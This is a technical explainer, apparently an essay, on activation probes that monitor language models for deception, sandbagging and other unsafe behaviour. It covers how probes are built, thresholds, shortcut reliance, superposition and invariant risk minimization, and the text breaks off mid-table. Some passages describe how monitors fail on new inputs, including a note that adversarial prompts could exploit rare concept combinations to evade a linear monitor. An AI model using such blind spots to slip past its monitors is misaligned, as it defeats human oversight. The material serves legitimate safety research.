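# Activation monitors for unsafe behaviour: does restricting their features make them more reliable on new inputs?

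## How activation monitors work and what restricting them would mean

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations while the model runs and flags unsafe behaviour, such as deception or help with a cyberattack. The language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, often with thousands of entries, which is the token's activation at that layer. The classifier is called a probe. A linear probe, the simplest and most common kind, scores an activation by taking a weighted sum of its entries.

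Developers want such monitors because they take little compute to run and because a model's text can mislead. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) points to strategic deception and to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability during an evaluation. But monitors often do almost perfectly in-distribution, on examples from the same source as their training data, and much worse out-of-distribution, on examples from a different source. One proposed remedy is to limit the probe to a few directions or features of the activation, accepting some loss of accuracy on familiar data in the hope that the monitor will be more reliable on new data.

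### Building a monitor

Building an activation monitor starts with labelled text. For a monitor of high-stakes conversations, where a bad answer could do substantial harm, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent situations and then write user messages for each in varied tones, lengths and languages (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 2025). For a monitor of deception, Yoo and Skapars took replies from role-playing scenarios, had GPT-4o label each one as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and dropped the ambiguous ones (*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, 2026).

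The next step is to run the language model over every text and record its activations at one layer. Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta whose activations have 4,096 entries. Kramár, Engels and colleagues used a middle layer in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), whose findings informed the monitors that Google runs on its Gemini models.

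A text of *n* tokens yields *n* activations at that layer, but the monitor must usually give one verdict on the whole text, so the activations or their scores have to be combined, which is called pooling. Yoo and Skapars averaged over the tokens of the model's reply. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, kept only the activation at the last token of the user's message. Other monitors score every token and take the maximum, or average the tokens using weights that are also learned in training. Averaging dilutes a single harmful sentence in a long document, while taking the maximum can let one odd token decide the verdict.

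Then comes the fit. Write *x* for the pooled activation, with entries x₁ to x_d. A linear probe computes the score

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and logistic regression turns the score into a probability that the text is unsafe, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Training adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* to minimize the average cross-entropy, which is −log p for an unsafe text and −log(1 − p) for a safe one, so that a confident mistake costs the most. The weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Movement at right angles to *w* changes nothing. Two probes with equal accuracy on the training texts may point in quite different directions, and much of the argument over restriction is about which of these directions training picks.

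Running the probe takes almost no extra computation, because the language model has to compute the activations anyway to answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe adds about 4,096 multiplications per token, while a second model of the same size reading the same text would add roughly 8 billion. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than monitors that are themselves language models. However, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows formally that an activation holds no information about the label beyond what is in the full input, because it is a fixed function of that input. The probe's advantage is that the model has already extracted the information.

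### From scores to alarms

A monitor raises an alarm only when a text's score exceeds a threshold, τ. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the usual rule for setting τ as a quantile: a share α of the scores on a set of benign prompts must lie above it, where α is the chosen false-alarm budget. With 1,000 benign prompts and a budget of 1 percent, ten prompts score above τ. The false positive rate is the share of safe texts that raise an alarm, and the false negative rate is the share of unsafe texts that don't. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but increases the false negative rate.

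Researchers mostly summarize a probe with a number that involves no threshold at all. AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unsafe example scores higher than a random safe one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a random unsafe example and S⁻ that of a random safe one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

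AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same while a fixed threshold stops working. Suppose benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unsafe scores with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. AUROC is then about 0.98, and a threshold of 2.33 gives 1 percent false positives and catches 75 percent of unsafe texts. If longer prompts or another language in new traffic add 1 to every score, AUROC does not change, but false positives rise to about 9 percent. If the new traffic instead subtracts 1 from every score, false positives nearly disappear, but the monitor catches only 37 percent of unsafe texts. Tehabsim and colleagues use the term calibration transfer for a threshold's ability to stay within its false-positive budget on a different benign population.

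The developer can fix an outdated threshold by recomputing τ on benign text from the new setting, but some failures would remain. For example, attacks of one type might all score above 95 percent of benign texts and below the remaining 5 percent. The AUROC for that type would be 0.95, yet at a budget of 1 percent the monitor would catch none of them. Tehabsim and colleagues call this an operating-point failure, and distinguish it from a ranking failure, in which the probe ranks the attacks poorly against benign text. Restricting a probe's features changes its weights and so may improve the ranking, but an outdated threshold would still need new benign data.

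Two calculations by Gao show that monitors have little room for error in practice. If a monitor checks an agent (a language model that acts through tools) ten times during a task, and each check has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it will interrupt 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, of harmless tasks. Certifying with 95 percent confidence that a threshold keeps the false-alarm rate within 5 percent takes at least 59 independent benign examples. By the same formula, a 1 percent limit takes 299.

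### Fitting noise and relying on shortcuts

Two different problems can make a probe do well on its training data and badly elsewhere. People tend to call both overfitting, but they need different fixes.

The more familiar fault is fitting noise. Activations have so many entries that a linear probe can often fit meaningless labels perfectly. For example, if 1,000 activations have 4,096 entries each and no activation is a weighted sum of the others, some probe will separate them perfectly even when the labels are assigned by coin toss. Requiring a score of +1 for every head and −1 for every tail gives 1,000 linear equations in 4,096 unknown weights, and under this condition they always have a solution.

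Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the general rule. As Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it, the number of ways to label *p* points in general position in *N* dimensions so that a flat boundary separates the classes is

C(p, N) = 2 × [ (p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1) ]

out of 2^p possible labellings. As long as *p* is no larger than *N*, the count equals 2^p and every labelling is separable. At *p* = 2*N* exactly half of them are. The theorem assumes a boundary through the origin, as Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, state it, and an offset *b* acts as one more dimension. Perfect accuracy on 1,000 training texts is therefore no evidence, taken alone, that a probe has found anything. But noise fitting is easy to expose, since the rule fails on fresh examples from the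 same source, and enough additional examples from that source will cure it.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of feature. Overfitting features work only on the training examples, shortcut features also work on new examples from the same source, and intended features still work when the source changes. Testing on new examples from the same source therefore exposes overfitting but not shortcuts. In one of the paper's cases, a classifier of chest X-rays had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to guess the diagnosis. It did poorly on scans from other hospitals.

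Training data for monitors can also contain shortcuts, because developers assemble it from existing datasets, many of which contain only malicious or only benign text. Fomin describes a classifier that might learn that text formatted like WildJailbreak, a source of attack prompts, is malicious and that text formatted like the Enron archive of office emails is benign. Using ten times as much text from both sources would not change that correlation. Geirhos and colleagues argue more generally that shortcut opportunities persist when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude.

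*Probing the Probes* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a feature's correlation with a concept is spurious if the feature helps to predict the concept but the concept could be present without it. A monitor's reliability on new inputs depends on whether the correlation holds there, and a correlation that is spurious in this causal sense may still hold. For example, if a flattering tone accompanies deception in every setting where the monitor is run, using the tone as a predictor does no harm, even though deception could occur without it.

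If restricting a probe's features improves its performance on new inputs, the probe may be fitting less noise or relying less on shortcuts. A probe with fewer free weights almost automatically fits less noise. If that explains the whole improvement, more training text from the original source might have achieved it too, without giving up any features. But more of the same text cannot reduce the probe's reliance on shortcuts.

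### Compression, constraint and invariance

Feature restriction is any step that limits what a probe may use. The methods fall into three families.

Compression replaces each activation with a shorter vector before fitting the probe. Yoo and Skapars first standardize the activations, so that every entry has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data. They then compute principal components (PCs), which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. They keep the top 100 and fit a logistic regression on the activations' coordinates along a subset of these. A probe on ten PCs has ten weights instead of 4,096. The choice of PCs matters a good deal, because the ranking doesn't use labels and a PC may rank high because the prompts differ in length or format.

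The other common tool for compression is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained without labels to represent each activation using a few features from a large dictionary. In the version that Fomin uses, the features are z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), where *h* is the activation, W_enc and b_enc are learned, and σ sets most entries to zero. The dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B holds 131,072 features. A probe on all of them has far more weights than a probe on the raw activation, so the restriction comes from keeping only a few features, ideally ones whose meaning a person can check by reading the texts that activate them most.

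Constraining a monitor keeps the whole activation as input but limits the weights. Regularization usually does this by adding a penalty λ(w₁² + … + w_d²) to the training loss, so that training keeps a large weight only if it improves the fit enough to offset the penalty. A stricter method fixes the direction of the weights as the difference between the mean unsafe activation and the mean safe activation, so that training sets only the threshold. If the penalty excludes the offset *b*, then as λ grows without limit, the weights of a regularized logistic regression shrink toward zero and their direction approaches this same difference of means. Neither method can distinguish a shortcut from a real sign of unsafe behaviour. If the unsafe texts all share a format that the safe texts lack, the difference of means will partly reflect that format.

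Invariance-seeking methods use information about which dataset each example came from, which compression and constraint normally ignore. They treat each dataset as an environment, a data source that shares the task with the others but differs in incidental ways. A penalty can then push training toward features that support the same classifier in every environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) defines an *invariant predictor* as one whose classifier is optimal in all environments at once.

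A projection can instead remove the directions that identify the dataset. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change to the activations that stops every linear classifier from detecting a chosen attribute. It relies on a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the mean activation is the same for every value of the attribute. If the attribute is dataset identity, the projection gives all datasets the same mean and keeps any differences between safe and unsafe text that lie outside the removed directions. How much remains depends on how safe and unsafe text are distributed across the datasets. If each dataset contains only safe or only unsafe text, giving the datasets equal means also gives the two classes equal means, so no linear probe can detect the label.

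### The proposal as three claims

Mahadik and Skapars's central question is whether some low-dimensional subspace captures harmful behaviour more robustly "while leaving out spuriously correlative features". Yoo and Skapars similarly conclude that building a robust probe depends partly on choosing where in activation space to look. The proposal makes three claims.

1. Monitors on raw activations rely on incidental directions, which predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.
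2. A restriction can remove these directions and keep the signal.
3. The gain on new inputs outweighs the loss on familiar ones.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, give a theoretical argument for the claim about incidental directions that does not depend on any particular dataset. They assume conditions as favourable as possible to a clean probe. The concept's own features separate the classes perfectly and occupy different entries of the activation from everything else. The probe is trained to maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples, and logistic regression on separable data approaches the same solution if it runs long enough. If the incidental features agree with the label on just those nearest examples, a small weight on these features moves the examples further from the boundary.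 This increases the margin, so training gives the incidental features a nonzero weight even though accuracy does not improve. The lemma makes some reliance on incidental features likely, but it does not establish how large the weight is or how badly a real monitor suffers from it on new data.

A projection can delete a shortcut without removing any of the signal only if the two occupy separate directions. The developer also has to work out which directions to delete, normally without labelled examples of the inputs that the monitor will later be used on.

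Whether restricting a probe's features gains more than it loses depends on how much of the traffic will be unfamiliar and how far that traffic will depart from the training data. For a linear classifier, one can calculate the break-even point under stated assumptions. A fair comparison should also include an unrestricted probe trained with some labelled text from the new setting, because a developer who can label even a little of that text may do better with this approach than by restricting features.

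## Theory: when dropping directions helps a linear classifier

A classifier with only two inputs is simple enough to show exactly when dropping one helps. Let the label y be +1 for unsafe text and −1 for safe text, with equal probability. Given y, the features x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Feature x₁ has mean y and represents a stable sign of unsafe behaviour, while x₂ has mean 2y and represents a shortcut such as formatting.

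### Two features, one of them unreliable

When two equally common classes differ only in their means and the features have equal, independent noise, the best linear classifier points along the difference between the means. Here that direction is (1, 2), so the classifier flags a text when the score x₁ + 2x₂ is positive. For unsafe text, the score has mean 1 + 4 = 5 and variance 1 + 4 = 5. The accuracy is therefore Φ(5/√5), or 98.7 percent, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. A classifier that uses only x₁ reaches Φ(1), or 84.1 percent.

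Now let the mean of x₂ change to m·y in deployment. A classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ then has accuracy

Φ( (w₁ + m·w₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²) )

with m = 2 on familiar data, m = 0 if x₂ loses its link to the label, and m = −2 if the link reverses.

| Weights on (x₁, x₂) | Familiar data | Link lost | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the best on training data | 98.7% | 67.3% | 9.0% |
| (1, ½), a compromise | 96.3% | 81.4% | 50.0% |
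| (1, 0), x₁ alone | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, analyse the same model with the same means. They prove that a linear classifier maximises the lower of its accuracies in the familiar and reversed cases only if it discards the shortcut entirely. Whatever the sign of w₂, that lower accuracy is Φ((w₁ − 2|w₂|)/√(w₁² + w₂²)), which cannot exceed Φ(1). Using x₁ alone is therefore the right choice for a developer who wants a guarantee against reversal, but a poor one for a developer who expects the link only to weaken, since the compromise loses 2.4 points on familiar data and still gets 81.4 percent when the link disappears.

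Ordinary regularization doesn't find the compromise, since the difference of means that a heavy penalty leads to is (1, 2) again.

All of this assumes that x₂ is the unreliable feature. If its link to the label holds everywhere, dropping it only lowers accuracy, by 14.6 points. If x₁ loses its link to the label instead, a classifier on x₁ alone does no better than chance, while the full classifier still gets 96.3 percent. Training data from a single source can't show which case applies, because both features predict the label there, and x₂ predicts it better.

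*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) reports that a classifier can rely on a shortcut feature like x₂ even when the stable features determine the label completely, so noise in x₁ need not be the reason for this reliance. The accuracy of a maximum-margin classifier on new data fell steadily as the experimenters raised the shortcut's agreement with the label in training from 50 to 100 percent. This result fits the lemma of Kumar and colleagues, and also shows that the damage grows with the strength of the correlation.

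### The break-even share of novel inputs

Suppose a share q of deployment traffic is novel, in the sense that the shortcut has failed there. Write L for the accuracy that restriction loses on familiar data and G for the accuracy that it gains on novel data. Restriction pays when q·G is greater than (1 − q)·L, which means when q exceeds

q* = L / (L + G).

In the example, L is 98.7 − 84.1 = 14.6 points. If the link disappears, G is 16.9 points and q* is about 46 percent, so dropping x₂ helps overall only if the link is missing in nearly half of the traffic or more. If the link reverses, G is 75.1 points and q* is about 16 percent.

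This calculation counts unfamiliar inputs as familiar if x₂ still works on them. If the link holds in half of all unfamiliar inputs, the required share of unfamiliar inputs doubles, to about 93 percent if the link is lost in the other half and 33 percent if it is reversed there.

The measure of performance matters as well. Monitors usually run on a tight false-alarm budget, and a weak classifier suffers badly under one. Suppose the developer sets the threshold separately in each setting, so that 1 percent of safe texts raise an alarm. On familiar data the full classifier then catches 98.4 percent of unsafe texts and x₁ alone catches 37.2 percent. Where the link has disappeared, the full classifier catches 7.6 percent and x₁ alone still catches 37.2. The loss is now 61 points against a gain of 30, which puts the break-even share at 67 percent. For a reversed link it is 62 percent, up from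 16. Restriction looks far less attractive at this operating point than it does on accuracy. (The formula works for any quantity that averages over inputs, such as accuracy or the catch rate. It does not work for AUROC, which compares pairs of examples that may come from different settings.)

The comparison so far also covers only two extremes, keeping the suspect feature at full weight and deleting it. At the 46 percent break-even point, both classifiers get about 84 percent of all traffic right, while the compromise weights from the table get 89 percent. Shrinking the feature's weight can therefore be better than deleting it when the developer knows which feature is suspect but not how often it will fail.

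### Side effects of deleting a shortcut

In the two-feature example, dropping x₂ lowers accuracy because x₂ carries information of its own. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that deletion can raise the error even when the shortcut adds no information. This happens when there are fewer training examples than features, for example when a probe on 4,096 entries is trained on 1,000 texts.

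Their simplest case is a regression with one training example. The target is 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the shortcut is s = z₁ + αz₂. The example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and the target is 2. Many sets of weights fit this example perfectly, and training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without the shortcut, the model puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. With the shortcut, it puts a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which gives z₂ an effective weight of α because s includes αz₂. Since the true weight on z₂ is 2, the model that uses the shortcut is closer to the truth whenever α is between 0 and 4.

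Their paper gives two general conditions that are together enough for deleting the shortcut to raise the error. First, in the directions that the training data never covers, the shortcut and the target are related on the test data with the same sign as in the directions that the training data does cover. Second, the weight on the shortcut is not too large. Both conditions can hold even if the dataset is balanced so that the shortcut and the target are statistically independent.

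Deleting a shortcut can also move weight onto other shortcuts. If two shortcuts both equal 1 on that single training example, the smallest weights are ⅔ on z₁ and ⅔ on each shortcut. Deleting one shortcut raises the weight on the other to 1. Khani and Liang found the same effect on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, where removing hair colour as a feature made a model more sensitive to earrings. Removing a known shortcut may therefore make a monitor depend more heavily on shortcuts that its developer hasn't identified.

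### Why principal components can keep a shortcut

A probe on few dimensions can still rely on a shortcut, as the two-feature example shows. Over the whole training set, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 5, and their covariance is 2. The first PC is therefore the direction (1, 2), with variance 6, and the second is (2, −1), with variance 1. A probe on the first PC alone uses a single dimension but is identical to the full classifier, with the same 9.0 percent accuracy when the link reverses. The second PC is useless, since 2x₁ − x₂ has mean 2y − 2y = 0 for both classes. Keeping both PCs restores the original data, so no choice of PCs isolates x₁.

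This happens because the gap between the classes is itself a source of variance. *Theoretical Analysis for the CommSense Measurement System* (2025), a paper on sensing with radio signals, gives the covariance of two equally common classes with means μ₀ and μ₁ and equal noise in every direction as

Σ = ½(σ₀² + σ₁²)·I + ¼(μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ

where σ₀² and σ₁² are the noise variances within the classes and I is the identity matrix. The second term adds variance only along the difference of means, so this direction becomes the first PC. The difference of means contains every feature that predicts the label, shortcuts included.

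Real activations have unequal noise, so some other direction may rank first. Even so, PCs are uncorrelated on the training data by construction, while a signal and a shortcut that both predict the label will normally be correlated, in which case they can't be two separate PCs. Selecting PCs, as Yoo and Skapars do on deception data, can still remove a shortcut to the extent that it also varies along PCs that carry little of the signal.

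Keeping only the top PCs can also discard the signal. In *Maximum Margin Principal Components* (2017), the class gap contributes variance in proportion to 4π(1 − π), where π is the share of one class. This factor is 1 for balanced classes but only 0.04 when 1 percent of the texts are unsafe. If a developer computes the PCs on realistic traffic, where unsafe text is rare, the direction that separates the classes may rank too low to be kept.

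Standardizing the features first divides x₂ by a larger standard deviation than x₁, because the class gap has inflated the variance of x₂. The first PC then gives x₂ only 0.63 times the weight of x₁, and a probe on it gets 97.2 percent on familiar data and 80.1 percent when x₂ loses its link to the class. This result doesn't show that compression itself adds robustness, because standardizing shrinks whichever feature separates the classes most strongly. If x₁ had been the shortcut, standardizing would have increased the probe's reliance on it.

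### Superposition and new combinations of concepts

In the argument so far, the stable signal has its own axis, but in a language model it probably doesn't. Under superposition, a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a linear probe can then be perfect on its training data but fail on new combinations of the concepts in that data.

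They write an activation as h = Wz. The vector z lists the strength of every concept, and nearly all its entries are zero for any one text. Each column of the matrix W, called the dictionary, is the direction of one concept. A rule such as "concept 1 is stronger than 0.5" is a flat boundary in the space of concepts, but the boundary may bend when W maps that space into fewer dimensions.

For example, a model might represent three concepts in two dimensions, along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Their strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃ lie between 0 and 1, so the activation has coordinates h₁ = z₁ − z₃ and h₂ = z₂ − z₃. A text is unsafe when z₁ exceeds 0.5. The training texts combine concepts 1 and 2, or concepts 2 and 3, but never 1 and 3. The probe "h₁ > 0.5" makes no mistakes on these texts, because h₁ equals z₁ when concept 3 is absent and is never positive when concept 1 is absent.

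A text with z₁ = 0.9 and z₃ = 0.6 is clearly unsafe, but its h₁ is only 0.3, so the probe misses it. If strengths are uniformly distributed, the probe misses three quarters of the unsafe texts that combine concepts 1 and 3. The activation still contains the information needed to catch them, because each pair of concepts occupies its own sector of the plane. A nonlinear rule can first identify which pair is present and then, for concepts 1 and 3, flag texts where h₁ − h₂ exceeds 0.5, but a single straight line cannot do both.

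For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues put the requirement at about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical activation with 4,096 entries is therefore large enough for nonlinear recovery but far too small for linear recovery. With m concepts and k active, the formula is k·ln(m/k) for nonlinear recovery and (k²/ln k)·ln(m/k) for linear recovery.

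The figure of 20,000 is weaker evidence against linear probes than it looks. It takes a growth rate from Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, and sets the unknown constant to 1. Their theorem also has a condition: the permitted error must exceed √5·k^(3/2)/√m. For these values that is about 2.2, although concept strengths only run from −1 to 1, so the theorem doesn't cover the case. (A companion theorem on yes-or-no concepts states a looser condition, but its proof uses the same lemma about matrix rank and seems to need a similar restriction.)

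More importantly, the theorem concerns the worst case, in which one set of linear readouts must recover every concept in every possible combination. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that average accuracy can behave differently. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that if concept directions are random, the number of dimensions sufficient for typical inputs grows only as k·log m. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, reach a similar result: with d dimensions, a one-step readout can identify a random set of active concepts with high probability when the set's size is up to the order of d/log m. With the constant again set to 1, that is roughly 300 active concepts out of a million in 4,096 dimensions.

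A monitor also needs to read only one concept, or a few. In Vompa's setting, the chance that the other concepts disturb a single readout by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2k). With 4,096 dimensions, 100 active concepts and ε = 0.5, this bound is 1.2 percent. By the same bound, reading all million concepts at once to the same tolerance, with a 1 percent chance of any failure, would take about 15,300 dimensions. So superposition alone doesn't make a linear monitor fail on ordinary traffic. But an attacker who searches for prompts that evade the monitor may well find the rare combinations that typical-case results leave out.

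### The test on held-out combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested their argument on synthetic data, where they knew the true dictionary. They generated sparse concept vectors, used a random matrix to map them into fewer dimensions, and labelled each example by whether concept 1 exceeded 0.5. Concept 1 appeared only alongside concepts from the first half of the list in training, and only alongside concepts from the second half in the out-of-distribution test.

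The nonlinear method was sparse coding. For each activation h, it finds the concept strengths z that minimize ½‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The second term penalizes the sum of absolute strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. A logistic classifier then predicted the label from the recovered strengths. With the true dictionary, this reached about 97 percent accuracy on the held-out combinations at every size from 50 to 10,000 concepts. With a dictionary learned from the data, it reached 92 percent for up to 500 concepts, compared with 83 percent for a linear probe on the raw activations. Beyond 500 concepts, the learned dictionary got worse and the method became less accurate than the probe.

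Sparse autoencoders offered no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size. To find out why, the experimenters kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its one-pass encoder with the full optimization. Recovery of the true concepts barely improved, because the dictionary's directions were wrong. In a problem with 100 concepts, more data greatly improved dictionary learning but not the autoencoders. With dictionary learning, the correlation between recovered and true concepts rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 training examples.

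The learned dictionary is therefore the bottleneck, and a language model's true dictionary is unknown and presumably much larger than 10,000 entries. Shi and colleagues likewise treat finding the dictionary and reading concepts through a known one as separate problems. The tests on real activations do not settle the main claim because they were all in-distribution, since no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. On eight text-classification datasets with Google's Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8 percent, the linear probe 95.6 and the autoencoder 94.6.

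### What superposition implies for compression

A linear probe fitted to a few linear directions of an activation is still a linear probe on the original activation, with its weights confined to those directions, so its decision boundary is still flat. In the three-concept example, keeping only h₁ leaves the failing probe unchanged and discards h₂, which a nonlinear rule would need. A sparse autoencoder has a nonlinear encoder and could in principle do better, but whether it does on real monitors depends on its dictionary.

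Compression can also make a concept harder to read. If concept directions are random and k concepts of strength 1 are active, their combined interference with the readout of one concept has a standard deviation of about √(k/(fd)). Here d is the number of dimensions before compression, and f is the share of the concept's squared length that survives it. With 100 active concepts and all 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.16, and a threshold halfway between absent and present gives an error rate of about 0.07 percent. A random subspace of 100 dimensions keeps only 2.4 percent of the squared length, which makes the interference as large as the signal and raises the error rate to 31 percent. Principal components should do better than random directions if the concept varies a lot in the training texts. If they keep half of its squared length, the error rate is about 1.2 percent.

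Deleting a single known shortcut removes much less useful signal, but it still removes some. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that under superposition "one can't simply remove a direction", even a known one, because other concepts partly lie along it. If the shortcut's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction of the unsafe concept, removing it leaves 91 percent of that concept's squared length.

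## Theory: predictors that stay valid across environments

Training data from several sources can sometimes show which of two predictive features is unreliable, while data from a single source can't. Suppose that in the earlier two-feature classifier, with a stable feature x₁ and a shortcut x₂, the mean of x₂ is 2y in one dataset and y in another. The best weights are then (1, 2) in the first dataset and (1, 1) in the second. Only the weight on x₂ changes, so a developer can identify the shortcut without knowing what either feature represents.

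### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant Risk Minimization* turns this comparison into a training objective, usually called IRM. The predictor has two parts: a representation Φ, which transforms the input and may discard some of it, and a classifier w that acts on the result. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, IRM solves

minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: no other classifier on Φ has a lower loss than w in any training environment.

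Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the same sum without the condition. In the two-feature example, a representation that keeps only x₁ meets the condition, but one that keeps both features does not, because the best classifier then differs between the datasets.

The condition is expensive to enforce, since every candidate Φ poses a new training problem in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, therefore lets Φ produce the final score, fixes w at the number 1, and adds a penalty:

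Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ·(dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative shows whether multiplying every score by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the predictor is underconfident or overconfident there. The penalty is zero when this rescaling would not reduce the loss in any environment.

The best-known demonstration uses images of handwritten digits. The experimenters put digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which limited accuracy from shape alone to 75 percent. They coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80 percent of images in one training environment, 90 percent in the other, and 10 percent in the test environment. ERM reached 87.4 percent accuracy in training and 17.1 percent in the test. IRM reached 70.8 percent in training and 66.9 percent in the test.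 A network given only greyscale images reached 73.0 percent in the test.

Compared with ERM, IRM loses 16.6 points on familiar data and gains 49.8 where the colour reverses, so by the break-even formula it is more accurate overall if the reversal affects more than a quarter of the traffic. But the test result overstates IRM's performance, because the experimenters chose its training settings partly by looking at accuracy in the test environment, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*. IRM still clearly beat ERM when Kamath and colleagues compared the two across random settings. However, choosing the settings from the training environments alone, as a developer who doesn't know what the new inputs will look like must do, would have picked an IRM model with a higher test loss than a constant guess.

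### More environments than shortcuts

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows exactly how many environments IRM needs in a linear model. The model assumes that the stable features and the shortcuts are normally distributed around means that depend on the label. The stable features have the same distribution in every environment, while the means and variances of the shortcuts vary. The input is a linear mixture of the two sets of features, and both can be recovered from it. The share of positive labels is the same in every environment, and each environment supplies unlimited data.

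Whether IRM excludes shortcuts depends on the number of training environments, E, and the number of shortcut dimensions, d_e. If E is greater than d_e, every useful solution that meets IRM's condition uses no shortcuts, except in some degenerate cases. If E is d_e or less and the shortcut means are linearly independent, some solution that uses shortcuts also meets the condition and has a lower training loss than the best predictor without them. Even perfect optimization of IRM's objective then gives the wrong solution.

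Adding a second shortcut to the running example shows why. Let x₂ and x₃ have means 2y and y in the first environment, and y and 2y in the second. Each is unstable on its own, but their sum has mean 3y and the same variance in both environments, so it looks like a stable feature. A classifier that uses x₁ and this sum is right 99.0 percent of the time in both environments, against 84.1 percent for x₁ alone, and IRM selects that classifier. If both shortcuts later reverse, the classifier's accuracy falls to 6.8 percent. A third environment in which both means are 2y would show that the sum is unstable, because its mean there would be 4y.

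A predictor can meet IRM's condition without using the stable feature. In this example, the sum x₂ + x₃ meets it and is right 98.3 percent of the time by itself. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that predictors built only from shortcuts can meet the condition whenever E is at most d_e, and that these predictors beat the best stable predictor in every environment where the shortcuts are jointly more predictive than the stable features.

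The original IRM theorem, which covers linear regression, requires more environments. For an input with d entries and a representation of rank r, it requires at least d − r + d/r environments that differ sufficiently from one another. A rank-10 representation of a 4,096-entry activation would therefore need about 4,500 environments. Two were enough for the coloured digits. This is consistent with the smaller count of Rosenfeld and colleagues, since colour is a single shortcut, although coloured images are not a linear mixture of shape and colour.

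Better optimization can't make up for having too few environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) trains a separate classifier for each environment and averages them to form the final predictor. The equilibria of this game are exactly the invariant predictors, even for nonlinear classifiers, so the method avoids IRMv1's approximation but searches the same set of solutions. With too few environments, that set still contains predictors that use shortcuts.

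For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result. They construct a predictor that matches the ideal one on nearly all training inputs and has almost no penalty, yet behaves like ERM on environments far from the training ones. With 1,000 shortcut dimensions and a moderate value for the theorem's free constant (ε = 1.5), the two predictors differ on at most about 3 in 100 trillion training inputs. This proves that the objective can't rule out such a predictor, but not that training would find it. The result matters more for monitors that use neural-network probes than for those that use linear probes.

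### A penalty that misses its target

IRMv1 can fail even when there are enough environments. Kamath and colleagues reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, each +1 or −1. The shape bit matches the label 90 percent of the time in every environment. The colour bit disagrees with the label in a share β of cases, where β is 20 percent in one training environment, 25 percent in the other, and 90 percent in the test environment. The table gives each predictor's output when the shape bit is +1; the signs flip when it is −1. The loss is half the squared error.

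| Predictor | Output if colour agrees with shape | Output if colour conflicts | Loss at β = 20% | Loss at β = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
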